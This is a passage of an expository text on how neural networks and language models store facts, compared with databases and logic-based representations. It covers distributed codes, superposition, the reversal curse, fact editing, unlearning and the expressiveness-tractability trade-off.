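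More training on both birds would correct the network's errors about the ostrich. Training only on new material causes a more serious problem, because it can wipe out what the network learned earlier. *The stability-plasticity dilemma* attributes this *catastrophic forgetting* to overlap between the codes for different items, and lists three ways to reduce it: larger networks, codes with fewer active units, and mixing old examples with new ones. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* describes a network that learned categories in blocks. Its performance on category A dropped dramatically while it trained on category B, and it did better when the examples were interleaved.

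Setting the "bird" input to 0 would also remove the interference. The inputs for the canary and the ostrich would then be (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which don't overlap, so correcting the output for one wouldn't change the output for the other. But nothing the network learned about canaries and ostriches would help it with a third bird.

### Local and distributed codes

In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) call a code *local* if it uses one unit for each item. In a *distributed representation*, each item is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit helps represent many items. For example, the codes (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1) are slightly distributed because both use the first unit.

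In one example, a network learns that chimpanzees like onions. Training changes the weights from every unit in the chimpanzee pattern, including those active for all apes, so the network also becomes more likely to output that gorillas like onions. If it later learns that gibbons and orangutans don't, the corrections remove the association with liking onions from the units that all apes share but leave it on the units that distinguish chimpanzees. The result works rather like an exception in a semantic network, though nobody had to decide whether to store the fact under apes or chimpanzees.

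In a distributed memory, a pattern that is not active does not exist anywhere in the network. The weights let the network recreate the pattern from part of it, and each weight helps recreate many patterns. Hinton and colleagues concluded that it is impossible to point to the place where a particular memory is stored, and noted that recall becomes hard to distinguish from plausible invention. A database returns nothing when it has no row for an item, but such a network settles on whatever pattern best fits the description, whether or not the item was in its training data.

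They saw distributed codes as one way to build semantic networks and similar schemes out of simple units, rather than as a rival to them. They thought this way of building them added some useful properties, such as automatic generalisation.

### Why inner units have no labels

In the small network, a person decided that the first input would stand for "bird". Nobody chooses a meaning for the *hidden* units, which are the units in the middle layers of a practical network. Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, points out that training never specifies what values these units should take. The training examples specify only the inputs and the correct outputs, and many different inner codes can connect them.

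Here are three networks with two hidden units each. As before, the output for "flies" is a weighted sum, this time of the hidden units' activations:

| Network | Hidden code for canary | Hidden code for ostrich | Output weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | (1/2, 1/2) |
| 3 | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, −1) |

Each network gives 1 for the canary and 0 for the ostrich. Someone looking inside network 1 might label its units "canary" and "ostrich". Those labels would make no sense in network 2, where one unit is on for both birds and the second is positive for one bird and negative for the other.

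Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, show how general this is. If the hidden activations are *h* = *W*₁*x* and the outputs are *y* = *W*₂*h*, take any invertible matrix *Q*, replace *W*₁ with *QW*₁ and replace *W*₂ with *W*₂*Q*⁻¹. The new output is

*W*₂*Q*⁻¹*QW*₁*x* = *W*₂*W*₁*x*

which is the same as the old one for every possible input. The hidden units can now have completely different activations, so no amount of questioning would show what any one of them stands for.

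The choice of code can still affect what later training changes. If training changes only the output weights to correct the fact about canaries, the ostrich's output stays the same in networks 1 and 2, because the canary and ostrich codes don't overlap. In network 3 they do, so the ostrich's output changes too.

This complete freedom exists only when the hidden layer is linear. Most networks apply a nonlinear function to each hidden unit, which rules out most changes of coordinates, though reordering the units still leaves the outputs unchanged. Training also produces some regularity. Saxe and colleagues found that linear networks trained from small random weights develop different individual units, but the similarities between their codes for different items are almost identical across networks. When networks start from large random weights, these similarities can differ too.

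### Learning Quillian's facts

In 1990 the psychologist David Rumelhart described a network that learned the kind of facts Quillian had put into a semantic network. Its inputs were eight living things (pine, oak, rose, daisy, robin, canary, sunfish and salmon) and four relations (is-a, is, can and has). Given "canary" and "can", it had to turn on the outputs for "grow", "move", "fly" and "sing". A layer of eight units between the inputs and outputs developed a pattern for each living thing.

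The weights started small and random, so at first the eight patterns were nearly the same. The patterns for plants and animals separated first, then those for birds and fish and for trees and flowers, and finally those for individual species. The network ended up with something like Quillian's hierarchy, but it consisted of how close the patterns were to each other, with no is-a links to follow.

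Rumelhart then added an input for "sparrow" and trained only the weights leading from it. The training facts were that a sparrow is a bird, an animal and a living thing. The sparrow's pattern became similar to those of the robin and the canary. When tested on other relations, the network gave "grow", "move" and "fly" for what a sparrow can do, and "skin", "wings" and "feathers" for what it has. A semantic network would get these answers by inheritance, but Rumelhart's network gave intermediate values for properties that vary between birds. *A PDP approach to semantic cognition* uses the same network to argue that infants' first concepts may come from noticing which properties occur together.

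Saxe and colleagues worked out why broad distinctions come first by studying a linear network with one hidden layer, which is simple enough to solve exactly. They used a standard technique, singular value decomposition, to break a table of items and properties into separate distinctions. Each distinction has a strength *s*, which is larger if it accounts for more of the table. The time needed to learn it is about

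(*τ*/*s*) ln(*s*/*ε*)

where *τ* depends on the size of the training steps and *ε* is the small strength that the distinction has at the start. Stronger distinctions therefore take less time.

For example, take a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All four grow, the animals move, the plants have roots, and each has one property of its own: flying, swimming, bark or petals. What all four have in common has a strength of √7, or about 2.6. The distinction between animals and plants has a strength of √3, or about 1.7, while those between bird and fish and between tree and flower each have a strength of 1. If the network learned these strictly one after another, its output for "can fly" would change like this:

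| Learned so far | Canary | Salmon | Oak and rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| What all four share | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Animals and plants | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Bird and fish | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Partway through training, the network's output moves towards the false answer that salmon can fly, although no training example suggested it. Saxe and colleagues compare such mistakes to young children's belief that worms have bones. They occur because training reduces the total error over all items and properties, and the quickest way to do that can make a few answers temporarily worse. Saxe and colleagues prove that a network with no hidden layer, which learns all the distinctions at about the same time, never makes this kind of mistake.

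Their network leaves out a great deal, including anything that depends on context, and they acknowledge that it captures very little of how people handle meaning. But Rumelhart's more complicated, nonlinear network learned its distinctions in the same order as theirs.

### More features than units

A network can also store more features than it has units, which researchers call *superposition*. Each feature gets its own direction in the space of activations, and the directions overlap slightly.

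Two units can hold three features this way. For example, "canary" could have the direction (1, 0), "ostrich" the direction (−1/2, √3/2) and "salmon" the direction (−1/2, −√3/2), which are 120 degrees apart. To read a feature, the network multiplies each unit's activation by the matching component of that feature's direction, adds the products and replaces a negative total with 0. If only "canary" is active, the three readings are 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. If "canary" and "ostrich" are both active, their readings drop to 1/2 each, and "salmon" still reads 0. If all three are active, their directions cancel out and every reading is 0.

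Superposition therefore works well only when few features are active at once. This is usually the case in language, since most passages have nothing to do with canaries, ostriches or salmon. Superposition also works much better with more units. With *d* units, at most *d* directions can be exactly perpendicular, but the number of directions that can be nearly perpendicular grows exponentially with *d*. One drawback is that a single unit may respond to several unrelated features, so researchers use separate tools, such as sparse autoencoders, to try to distinguish them.

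Hinton and colleagues had studied a similar trade-off in 1986, in a scheme they called *coarse coding*. Each unit responds to anything within a zone of radius *r*, and *n* such units can locate a single point in *k*-dimensional space with a precision proportional to *nr*^(*k*−1). Larger zones therefore locate the point more precisely, provided many of them overlap. In six dimensions, doubling the radius makes the code 32 times as precise. This scheme also breaks down if many points are present at once.

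### How a transformer recalls a fact

Nearly all language models are transformers. A transformer first turns each token into a list of numbers called its *embedding*, then passes these lists through a series of layers. Each layer has two main parts. *Attention* moves information between different positions in the text. An *MLP* (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that works on each position separately. Both parts add their results to the list at each position, and the model computes its prediction from the final list at the last position.

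To complete "The canary is a kind of", a model without access to a database has to rely on its *parametric knowledge*, which means whatever it can answer from its weights alone. In 2021 Mor Geva and colleagues proposed that the MLPs store such facts as pairs of keys and values. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) writes the idea as

*y* = Σ *σ*(*x* · *k*ᵢ) *v*ᵢ

Each hidden unit *i* has a key *k*ᵢ, made of its incoming weights, and a value *v*ᵢ, made of its outgoing weights. The unit compares its key with the current activations *x*, and the function *σ* turns the result into the unit's activation. The MLP multiplies the unit's value by this activation and adds the product to its output. If a unit's key matches the pattern for "canary", the unit's value might push the model towards "bird". Unlike a database key, a unit's key can match partly, and the output usually combines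 the values of many units.

Experiments that altered a model's activations partway through a computation seemed to support this, and suggested that the MLPs in the middle layers are the main store. On this account, those MLPs look up facts about the canary, and attention brings the information to the last position, where the model uses it.

Later work supports parts of the account. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025) shows that a transformer can recall facts from an MLP that researchers designed to hold them. They had to change the usual architecture somewhat, so the result shows that the mechanism can work, but not that ordinary training produces it. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) comes closer to showing this, as it reports that trained MLPs behaved much like a hand-built one on a simple recall task. However, models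 differ in where recall takes place. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) describes experiments that switched off attention or the MLPs in different layers. Recall depended mainly on the MLPs in LLaMA models, but on attention in the early layers in Qwen models. Differences such as MLP size did not consistently explain this.

### Facts in the geometry of embeddings

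A more basic revision concerns what the MLPs do. In the key-value account, the embedding for "canary" could be an arbitrary code, like a catalogue number, because the facts are elsewhere. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, argue that the embeddings themselves often hold much of the information. If Φ(*u*) is the embedding of item *u*, a lookup table scores how well *u* and *v* go together as

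Φ(*u*)ᵀ *W* Φ(*v*)

where the matrix *W* records which pairs occurred in training. In what they call geometric memory, the score is simply Φ(*u*) · Φ(*v*), because training has moved related items close together. This is less exact than a table, but it can also relate items that never appeared together.

To test this, they trained a transformer to memorise a large graph of many separate paths from one central point. The training data included every link and the complete paths to some of the endpoints. The model then had to produce the paths to the other endpoints, and it succeeded even on very large graphs. This should be extremely hard with only a lookup table, because the model would have to learn to chain many lookups with no guidance on the steps in between. Noroozizadeh and colleagues can't fully explain why training produces the geometric solution rather than a lookup table, which would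 fit the memorised links equally well.

*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) shows how this could work for facts with several relations. In its construction, a subject's embedding contains the subject's answer for each relation. The embedding for "ostrich" would combine a vector for "bird" under the relation "kind" with one for "no" under "flies", like a frame with its slots filled in. The MLP then only has to pick out the slot for the relation being queried. With *R* relations and *N* subjects, the embeddings need a number of dimensions proportional to *R* log *N*, so doubling the number of subjects adds only a fixed number of dimensions to each embedding. Total storage still grows with the number of facts, because every subject needs its own embedding.

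They trained small one-layer transformers on random facts about 4,096 subjects and found this structure. With 16 relations, 128 dimensions were enough for perfect recall, while a version with fixed random embeddings needed at least 512. They then froze a trained MLP, made up a new set of facts and calculated embeddings to match them. The MLP answered many questions about the new facts without retraining, which it could hardly have done if it had been storing the original facts.

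When the embeddings were too small, between 78% and 84% of the models' errors were correct answers to a different question about the same subject, like naming the city where a person works when asked where that person was born. By chance, this would happen less than 1% of the time.

The evidence from real language models is weaker. Ravfogel and colleagues tested three of them, using only facts that each model knew, and tried to read the answers from the activations at the subject's last token with a simple linear formula. They got 53% to 55% right, compared with 14% to 18% for always guessing the most common answer. This worked best about three quarters of the way through the layers, so most of the structure seems to build up as the model processes the text. The result shows that the activations contain the information in a simple form, but not that the model uses it in that form. An MLP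 in a real model may well look up some facts and select others.

If facts depend on the positions of embeddings, correcting one fact could cause the same problem as in the three-weight example, on a much larger scale. Moving one item's embedding changes its relation to all the others, and Noroozizadeh and colleagues suggest that this may limit how well anyone can edit or erase a single fact.

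## What can be done with the facts in a language model's weights

If a database contains a fact, a suitable query will retrieve it. A language model, however, can answer one question about a fact correctly and get another wrong, even when the second needs no further information. Researchers have measured how often this happens when a model has to recall a fact, reverse it, combine it with another fact or replace it.

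### Facts that a model holds but cannot recall

The rock band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. If a model fails to name the band that played its first gig there, its weights may not contain the fact, or the question may have failed to bring it out. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tried to distinguish these cases using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. For each fact, they gave a model the source text up to the word that completes the fact, and had it continue the sentence or answer a question about it. They counted the fact as *encoded* if more than half of the model's answers on either task were right. They also asked four questions without the source text, two about the club and two about the band. They counted the model as *knowing* the fact only if it answered each of the four correctly more than half the time.

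GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, two leading models of 2025, encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. When they had to answer immediately, they still failed to recall 26% to 34%. Letting them first write a *chain of thought*, intermediate text before the answer, reduced the failures to 11% or 12%.

Larger models were better mainly at encoding facts. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the model with 1 billion weights failed to encode 85% of the facts, and the model with 27 billion failed to encode 23%. But as the models got larger, a greater share of their errors came from facts they had encoded but could not recall. Rare facts were the hardest to recall. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most visited Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the rare ones.

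Part of the gap between encoding and knowing comes from the definitions, since a fact counts as encoded after one success in two tasks but as known only after four out of four. A passage of about a hundred words also makes guessing easier, though the researchers tried to choose facts that were hard to guess. The effect of thinking is better evidence that the models hold facts they can't recall directly. In the models designed to think before answering, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the encoded facts that they had failed to recall without it, but at most 20% of the facts they had not encoded. Their repeated answers to the same question also became more consistent, which would be surprising if thinking only made their guesses more varied.

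The best models could recall 10% to 20% of the facts only with thinking, so skipping the thinking to save time would require some way to recognise when a model's first answer was unreliable. Databases have no real counterpart to this problem. A query for the band that first played at the Boardwalk either finds the row or shows that there isn't one, however obscure the band, and the user doesn't have to decide in advance whether the fact needs extra effort.

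### The reversal curse

In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues reported that a model trained on a fact in one order often cannot answer a question that requires the reverse order. They named this the *reversal curse*. For example, a model trained on "Alice's husband is Bob" may be unable to say who Bob's wife is. Strong models can often make the same inference when the sentence is in the prompt, so the difficulty is in using facts stored in the weights.

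Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, analyse how this happens in a transformer with one layer. For a single couple, one can write what such a model has learned about names as a small table of scores:

| Possible answer | Question mentions Alice | Question mentions Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | *a* | *x* |
| Bob | 1 | *b* |

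Training on "Alice's husband is Bob" produces the 1. The answer to "Who is Bob's wife?" depends on *x*, and this training doesn't raise *x* above the score for any other woman, so the model's answer is no better than a guess.

In *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained small models on invented people to test whether this failure comes from not learning that relations such as "husband" and "wife" go together. In these small models, the problem was the order of the names, not the meaning of the relation. Suppose the training text contains "Adam is the father of Ben". To answer "Who is the son of Adam?", a model must know that "son" is the inverse of "father", but it still goes from Adam to Ben, as the training sentence did. With enough training, the models got more than 95% of such questions right. They did far worse on "Who is the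 father of Ben?", which uses the same relation as the training sentence but goes from Ben to Adam. They had the same trouble with friendship, which works identically in both directions.

Current models still show a milder form of the reversal curse. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 directly recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts on questions in the original order and 74% on reversed questions. Thinking narrowed this gap from 9 percentage points to 2. Controlled experiments often find almost total failure on reversed questions. Current models probably do better because their training text mentions many facts in both orders. When Zhu and colleagues included both "chef is the job of Adam" and "Adam's job is chef" in the training data, accuracy in the two directions became nearly identical.

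On multiple-choice questions, Calderon and colleagues found that reversed questions were no harder than direct ones, and for 9 of their 13 models they were easier. They conclude that the models associate the two items in both directions and merely have trouble recalling the answer. This doesn't quite follow, because a model can answer such questions using only the direction it learned. If the options include Oasis, it can start from each band in turn and recall where that band first played. Someone with a printed telephone directory can likewise quickly find which of four people has a certain number by looking up each name. Thinking may help similarly, by letting the model come up with candidates and check them.

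In a database, a single row for Alice and Bob serves both questions.

### Training models to reverse facts

The most direct remedy is to write every fact both ways in the training data, but that means generating a great deal of text. Ma and colleagues found a cheaper one, which is to add sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice". These say nothing about who is married to whom. In the table of scores, they make *a* and *b* positive, say 1 each. Ma and colleagues show that training leads the one-layer model towards the table with the smallest total strength that fits the data, where the strengths are the singular values that also determined the order of learning in Saxe's linear networks. For this table, the total is

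√(3 + *x*² + 2|1 − *x*|)

which is about 2.24 when *x* is 0 and falls to its minimum of 2 when *x* is 1. Training therefore tends to fill in the missing link from Bob to Alice, and the word "wife" in the question favours Alice over Bob himself. Without the extra sentences, the smallest total is 1, with *a*, *b* and *x* all at 0.

The proof makes the idealised assumption that the model represents "husband" and "wife" as exact opposites. Still, when Ma and colleagues trained a real language model with a billion weights this way, its success rate on reversed questions rose from nearly zero to as much as 50%.

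Other methods change what the model has to predict. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, compared ordinary next-token training with training in which a model restores hidden words and can see the text on both sides. They trained the models on most facts in both directions but on some in only one, then tested the models on the missing direction. Ordinary training gave accuracy near zero. Restoring hidden words gave 100% on a simple artificial dataset, 86.4% on facts about invented celebrities and 60.2% on comparisons between nonsense words. When the researchers never hid the item that the reversed question asks for, accuracy fell to 0% on all three datasets. A model apparently has to practise producing that item, not just the other item in the fact.

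It is less obvious why practice with "___ is Bob" should help with "Bob is ___", where the gap is on the other side. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, offer an explanation for *masked diffusion models*, which generate text by filling in hidden words in any order instead of from left to right. In a one-layer model of this kind, the contribution of "Bob" to the score for "Alice" is a product

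*αY*

where *Y* records how strongly Bob suggests Alice and *α* is the attention that the gap pays to Bob. Position affects *α* but not *Y*, so both sentences use the same stored value.

They trained such models on pairs of letters in one order only. The models answered between 34% and 56% of reversed questions correctly, depending on sequence length, while a left-to-right model got 0%. The method of representing position also mattered, as expected from the theory. Reverse accuracy was above 99% with a method that only adds a fixed amount to the attention score for each distance, but about 12% to 28% with one that mixes position into each letter's representation, so that *Y* is no longer the same on both sides.

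### One stored fact or two?

A model that answers in both directions could still have learned each direction separately. Coda-Forno and colleagues found signs of this in the models that had learned to reverse facts. The activations behind a fact were far from those behind its reverse, and in one type of model they were about as far apart as those of unrelated facts. A simple classifier also couldn't reliably distinguish the step between a fact and its reverse from the step between that fact and certain others, which suggests that the models had no general operation for reversing. The classifier could only detect linear patterns, so it might have missed a more complicated operation.

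Kim and colleagues found the opposite in some of their networks trained on invented families, whose very different success with missing parents came up earlier. They tried to read each relation from the networks' activations with a score of the form

*s*ᵀ*M o*

where *s* and *o* are the activations for two people and *M* is a matrix for a relation such as "husband". Transposing *M* swaps the two people's roles, so a network with this structure gets the inverse relation from the same matrix. Multiplying two matrices combines two relations, and the husband of somebody's mother comes out as the father.

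In a network that had inferred nearly all of the missing parents, these scores picked out the right relative more than 95% of the time in the middle layers. Transposed and multiplied matrices also worked well. In a network that had failed to infer the parents, the scores were often little more accurate than chance, which is one third.

The disagreement seems to depend on how much the other training facts reveal about a missing one. In Kim's data, if Ann's husband is Ben and Ben's son is Carl, then Carl's father must be Ben. The networks could learn such patterns from 500 complete families, and they had already been trained to answer questions about Ann with Ben's name. Family members also shared a middle and last name, which narrowed the choice considerably. Coda-Forno and colleagues' models also saw many examples of reversal, but after ordinary training they still failed to reverse facts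 they had seen in only one direction.

Another possible cause is the penalty on large weights. All of Kim's networks failed when the penalty was weak, and only some succeeded even when it was strong. Neither group's experiments separate the effect of the penalty from that of the interlocking facts. Kim and colleagues also caution that they have not shown the same structure in large commercial models, which learn from much messier text.

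### Combining and comparing facts

The animal database could derive that canaries fly by joining two tables. To answer "In what year was Alice's husband born?", a language model has to do something similar: retrieve that her husband is Bob, then retrieve Bob's year of birth. To compare two people's ages, it has to look up both and determine which is larger.

Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained language models on made-up biographies so that they could control exactly what the models learned. The models were good at repeating a person's details. But unless they used a chain of thought both in training and when answering, they had trouble with simple operations on those details, such as deciding whether someone was born in an even-numbered month or which of two people had the earlier birthday. They failed almost completely at identifying a person from the details.

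Later work found the same weakness with two-step questions. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reviews studies in which models could answer both simple questions but still fail the combined one. In some cases, the model had retrieved the linking item, here Bob, but its later layers often didn't use it. This can happen because a transformer's layers run in a fixed order. If Bob emerges only in a late layer, the earlier layers that might supply his date of birth have already run. If the model first writes "Bob" in a chain of thought, the next pass starts with his name and can use every layer to look up the date.

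Language models can struggle to combine facts even when they don't have to recall them. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports a test in which the prompt contained all the necessary facts. It had seven short sentences. Three gave people's birth years, three said that someone was born in the same year as one of those people, and the last asked for a birth year. Guessing would be right 33.3% of the time. Transformers with 8 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens, were right only about 50% of the time, and most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when the researchers added 500 tokens of background text. These models are small by commercial standards, but the question is simple.

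More training on examples of a rule can help a model apply it. Zhu and colleagues trained their small models on examples of the rule that a father's father is a grandfather, then tested them on new names in the prompt. Accuracy was near 0% after 50,000 training samples and 47.6% after 100,000. Another approach replaces the written chain of thought with intermediate states inside the model. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) trains these states directly. On two-step questions, its method is nearly as accurate as a written chain of thought and takes less time. It beat other methods without a written chain by more than 20% on one version of the test and 7% on another.

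For a database, the number of steps hardly matters if the user has written out the joins. A language model has the advantage of not needing them written out, but it may skip a step and still give a confident answer.

### Changing one fact

In the two tables, changing a fact means changing a row. Researchers do something similar in a transformer with *locate-and-edit* methods, which began with ROME (Kevin Meng and colleagues, 2022). These methods treat an MLP's output matrix *W* as a store that maps a key *k*, the pattern of activations for a subject, to a value *Wk*.

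To locate a fact, the researchers corrupt the subject's name so that the model loses the answer, then restore its internal activations piece by piece to see which ones bring the answer back. Next they search for a value *z* that would make the model give the new answer. Finally they change the matrix:

new *W* = *W* + (*z* − *Wk*) *u*ᵀ, with *u* = *C*⁻¹*k* / (*k*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*)

Here *C* records which key components are usually large in ordinary text. Since *u*ᵀ*k* is 1, the new matrix maps *k* exactly to *z*. For any other key *k*′, the output changes by *u*ᵀ*k*′ times the correction.

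The earlier network with three weights shows what *C* is for. The canary's key is (1, 1, 0), the ostrich's is (1, 0, 1), and the canary's output has to change from 1 to 0. If *C* treats all components alike, *u* is (1/2, 1/2, 0) and the ostrich's output falls by 1/2, as it did with the ordinary training step. If the "bird" component is common in other text, so that *C* has 4, 1 and 1 on its diagonal, *u* is (0.2, 0.8, 0) and most of the change falls on the weight that belongs to canaries. The canary's output still falls to 0, but the ostrich's falls by only 0.2.

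An edit can also change the answers to too few questions. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (Guo, Mao and Guo, 2026) attributes this to what the key depends on. In a left-to-right model, the key at the subject's name depends only on the name and the text before it, so an edit works for sentences that start almost the same way but not reliably for paraphrases or reversed questions. In the masked diffusion models the paper studied, the first layer mixes the wording of the relation into the key, and the key also changes if the question starts from the other item in the fact.

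Their method therefore hides various parts of the edited sentence, averages the resulting keys, and installs a separate edit for each direction. They tested it on two diffusion models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B:

| Test after the edit | LLaDA-8B | Dream-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 98.5% | 97.7% |
| Paraphrase | 84.6% | 96.3% |
| Reversed question | 63.2% | 83.6% |
| Free answer to a rephrased question, exactly right | 12.6% | 20.2% |

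The first three rows come from one set of edits. The last row comes from another set, limited to questions that the models had got wrong before. On reversed questions, the unedited models already chose the new answer 22.4% and 20.3% of the time, and editing only the forward direction left these figures almost unchanged. Published editing methods for left-to-right models gain less than three percentage points on the same kind of question. The test in the last row is closest to how people use a model, and even the improved method usually fails to produce the exact answer there.

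### What else should change?

Correcting "salmon are birds" in a database also corrects its answers about whether salmon fly. Correcting a fact in a language model's weights may not correct the answers that depend on it. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tested whether successful edits carried over to their logical consequences, and reported scores of 0.33 for LLaDA and 0.50 for Dream. These scores are rough estimates at best, because they come from only nine edits to LLaDA and eight to Dream.

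Kim and colleagues obtained much clearer results with their invented families. They trained one layer of each network to give a woman a new husband, then asked about the husband's wife and children. Nearly every edit changed the intended fact. The networks that had learned to invert relations also updated most of the related facts and disturbed unrelated ones less, while the other networks updated almost none of the related facts. Across the networks, the accuracy of the matrix scores predicted how well changes would spread (*R*² = 0.939). An editing method may therefore be unable to produce consistent changes in a network that never learned how the facts are related.

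It can be hard to decide what a consistent change would be. Kim and colleagues count an edit as successful if the woman's children acquire her new husband as their father. That is reasonable if the old name was a mistake, but not if she has remarried. A database has the same problem if it stores only who is married to whom and derives parenthood from that. But its designer can add a column for biological fathers, or a rule about dates, and anyone can inspect the result. It is hard to tell beforehand which interpretation an edit to a network will follow.

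Editing one fact can also change others that have no logical connection with it. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) found effects well outside the edited subject's neighbourhood, and tried to predict them from the overlap between the model's internal representations of different facts. Across several models and editing methods, this measure of overlap correlated with the actual side effects 62.2% more strongly, on average, than a measure based on the similarity of training gradients. The overlap measure has been used to map 11,427 facts, which helps researchers choose what to check after an edit. In a database, changing the row for salmon cannot alter the row for an unrelated animal just because the two look alike.

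### Deleting a fact

*Machine unlearning* is the attempt to remove the influence of particular training data, such as somebody's private details, from a model. Ideally, the resulting model would behave as if it had never trained on that data. The surest method is to train again without the data, but this takes a great deal of computation for a large model. Methods that need less computation adjust the existing weights to make the unwanted answers less likely, or train the model to refuse or give some other answer, while trying to preserve its performance on everything else.

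If the model then stops answering, it may have lost the fact or only its ability to recall it. Researchers have often recovered supposedly deleted information by rephrasing the question or briefly training the model on related material, which suggests that many methods mostly impair recall. A fair test should therefore also include the source text that Calderon and colleagues used to detect encoded facts, questions in the other direction, and a chain of thought. Even retraining from scratch may not be enough if the remaining data imply the fact, since the model could work it out again.

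Deleting a row from a database removes it for every query, although copies may survive in backups and other tables may still imply the fact. Deletion can also cause wrong answers. If someone deletes the row recording that ostriches do not fly, the default for birds applies and the database returns that they do. The person who deleted the row can find the error by running one query and reading the rows behind the answer. After someone tries to delete a fact from a model's weights, the model's failure to produce it is evidence only about the questions that have been tried. This is one reason to keep facts that may need deleting in a separate store.

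## The trade-offs between formats

A separate store makes facts easier to delete, but somebody has to choose its format, and every format makes some tasks harder. Researchers have proved some of these trade-offs mathematically. For instance, a more expressive language may take far longer to reason in, and a compact structure can make simple questions about its contents hard to answer. The evidence for others comes mostly from experience, as with the claim that knowledge a machine learns for itself is harder for people to read.

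### Expressiveness and speed

A database table cannot record that Pip is a canary or an ostrich without specifying which. Levesque and Brachman (1985), in *A Fundamental Tradeoff in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, argue that this kind of limitation makes databases fast. In their example, a table of university courses lists two computer science courses, csc248 and csc373. To find out how many courses the department offers, a program counts those rows. Suppose someone also knows that csc148 or csc149 (or both) is a computer science course, and that the department's only course with an odd number is csc373. Then csc149 can't be one of its courses, so csc148 must be, which brings the total to three. A program can't get this answer by counting rows, because it has to consider the possibilities and rule some out.

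Brachman and Levesque (2005) point out that *n* either-or facts of this kind can leave 2ⁿ cases to check, so 30 of them can produce about a billion. First-order logic, the standard language of mathematical logic, can also express facts such as "Bill has a male cousin" without saying who the cousin is. Levesque and Brachman observe that an expressive language is useful mainly because it lets people leave such details unspecified. But no program can determine, for every pair of statements in first-order logic, whether one follows from the other.

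A very small addition to a language can make the difference. Brachman and Levesque (1984), in *The Tractability of Subsumption in Frame-Based Description Languages*, compared two languages for describing concepts. In each, a program has to decide whether one description includes another, as "person" includes "person with a child". The simpler language, called FL⁻, has three operators:

- AND combines descriptions, so (AND adult male) describes a man.
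- ALL restricts what something is related to, so (ALL child doctor) describes anyone whose children are all doctors.
- SOME requires at least one, so (SOME child) describes a parent.

The other language, FL, adds RESTR, which narrows a relation. For example, (RESTR child female) means "daughter".

In FL⁻, the program first rearranges both descriptions so that everything about all of a person's children is in one place. It then checks that each part of the more general description has a matching part in the more specific one. For descriptions of length *n*, the number of steps is roughly proportional to *n*².

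RESTR defeats this method because a conclusion can depend on several parts together. Suppose a description in FL says two things about a person:

- Every friend who has a rich child is a lawyer.
- Every friend whose rich children are all doctors is a lawyer.

It follows that all of this person's friends are lawyers. A friend with a rich child is a lawyer by the first statement. A friend with no rich children has no rich child who isn't a doctor, so that friend is a lawyer by the second statement. Neither statement is enough on its own, and the program has to consider two cases, even though FL has no word for "or".

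Brachman and Levesque proved that a fast method for FL would also give a fast way to tell whether one statement in propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not", implies another. Computer scientists strongly believe that no such method exists. For a description of length *n* = 50, *n*² is 2,500, while 2ⁿ is about a million billion.

It is hard to guess which additions will cause this. Brachman and Levesque found that FL⁻ stays fast when given operators for "at least two" and for chains of relations, which together can describe a person with at least two grandchildren. Nebel (1988) proved that the same kind of reasoning was intractable in KANDOR, an existing system that was supposed to have a fast and complete method for it.

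Levesque and Brachman recommended restricting the language. They acknowledged that their results concern the worst case and that a program might answer most questions quickly. But in their example, a robot has to find out where its umbrella is before it can act, and it gets stuck if such a simple question takes forever. Nobody knew how to describe an average question well enough to promise that this would be rare.

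Doyle and Patil (1991), in *Two Theses of Knowledge Representation*, replied that restricted languages just move the work elsewhere. They had used NIKL, a system with such restrictions, and found that people wrote their own additions for whatever the language couldn't express. These additions could be just as slow, and they differed between applications. Users also had to enter some concepts as undefined names. In FL⁻, for example, users can't define "person whose daughters are all doctors". If they enter it as an undefined name, the program can't work out that it includes everyone whose children are all doctors.

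Doyle and Patil preferred a fully expressive language with a program that decides how much time an answer is worth. They also noted that an operator that takes a lot of computation need not slow the system down much if people use it sparingly. This is a good argument against imposing one restricted language on everybody, but the mathematical result still applies. A system with an expressive language must sometimes take a very long time, leave a question unanswered or risk a wrong answer. Designers of web ontologies, which are shared vocabularies with logical definitions, now offer languages of different strengths. Large biomedical vocabularies often use one of the weaker languages because reasoning in it is fast.

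Levesque and Brachman pointed out that using English wouldn't avoid the problem, because English can express at least as much as first-order logic. A language model accepts questions in English but does only a limited amount of computation for each token, so it can't guarantee a correct answer to every question. Levesque and Brachman considered giving up some correctness for speed, but objected that it would then be very hard to specify what a system would answer. It is similarly hard to predict which two-step questions a language model will get right.

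### Size and answerable questions

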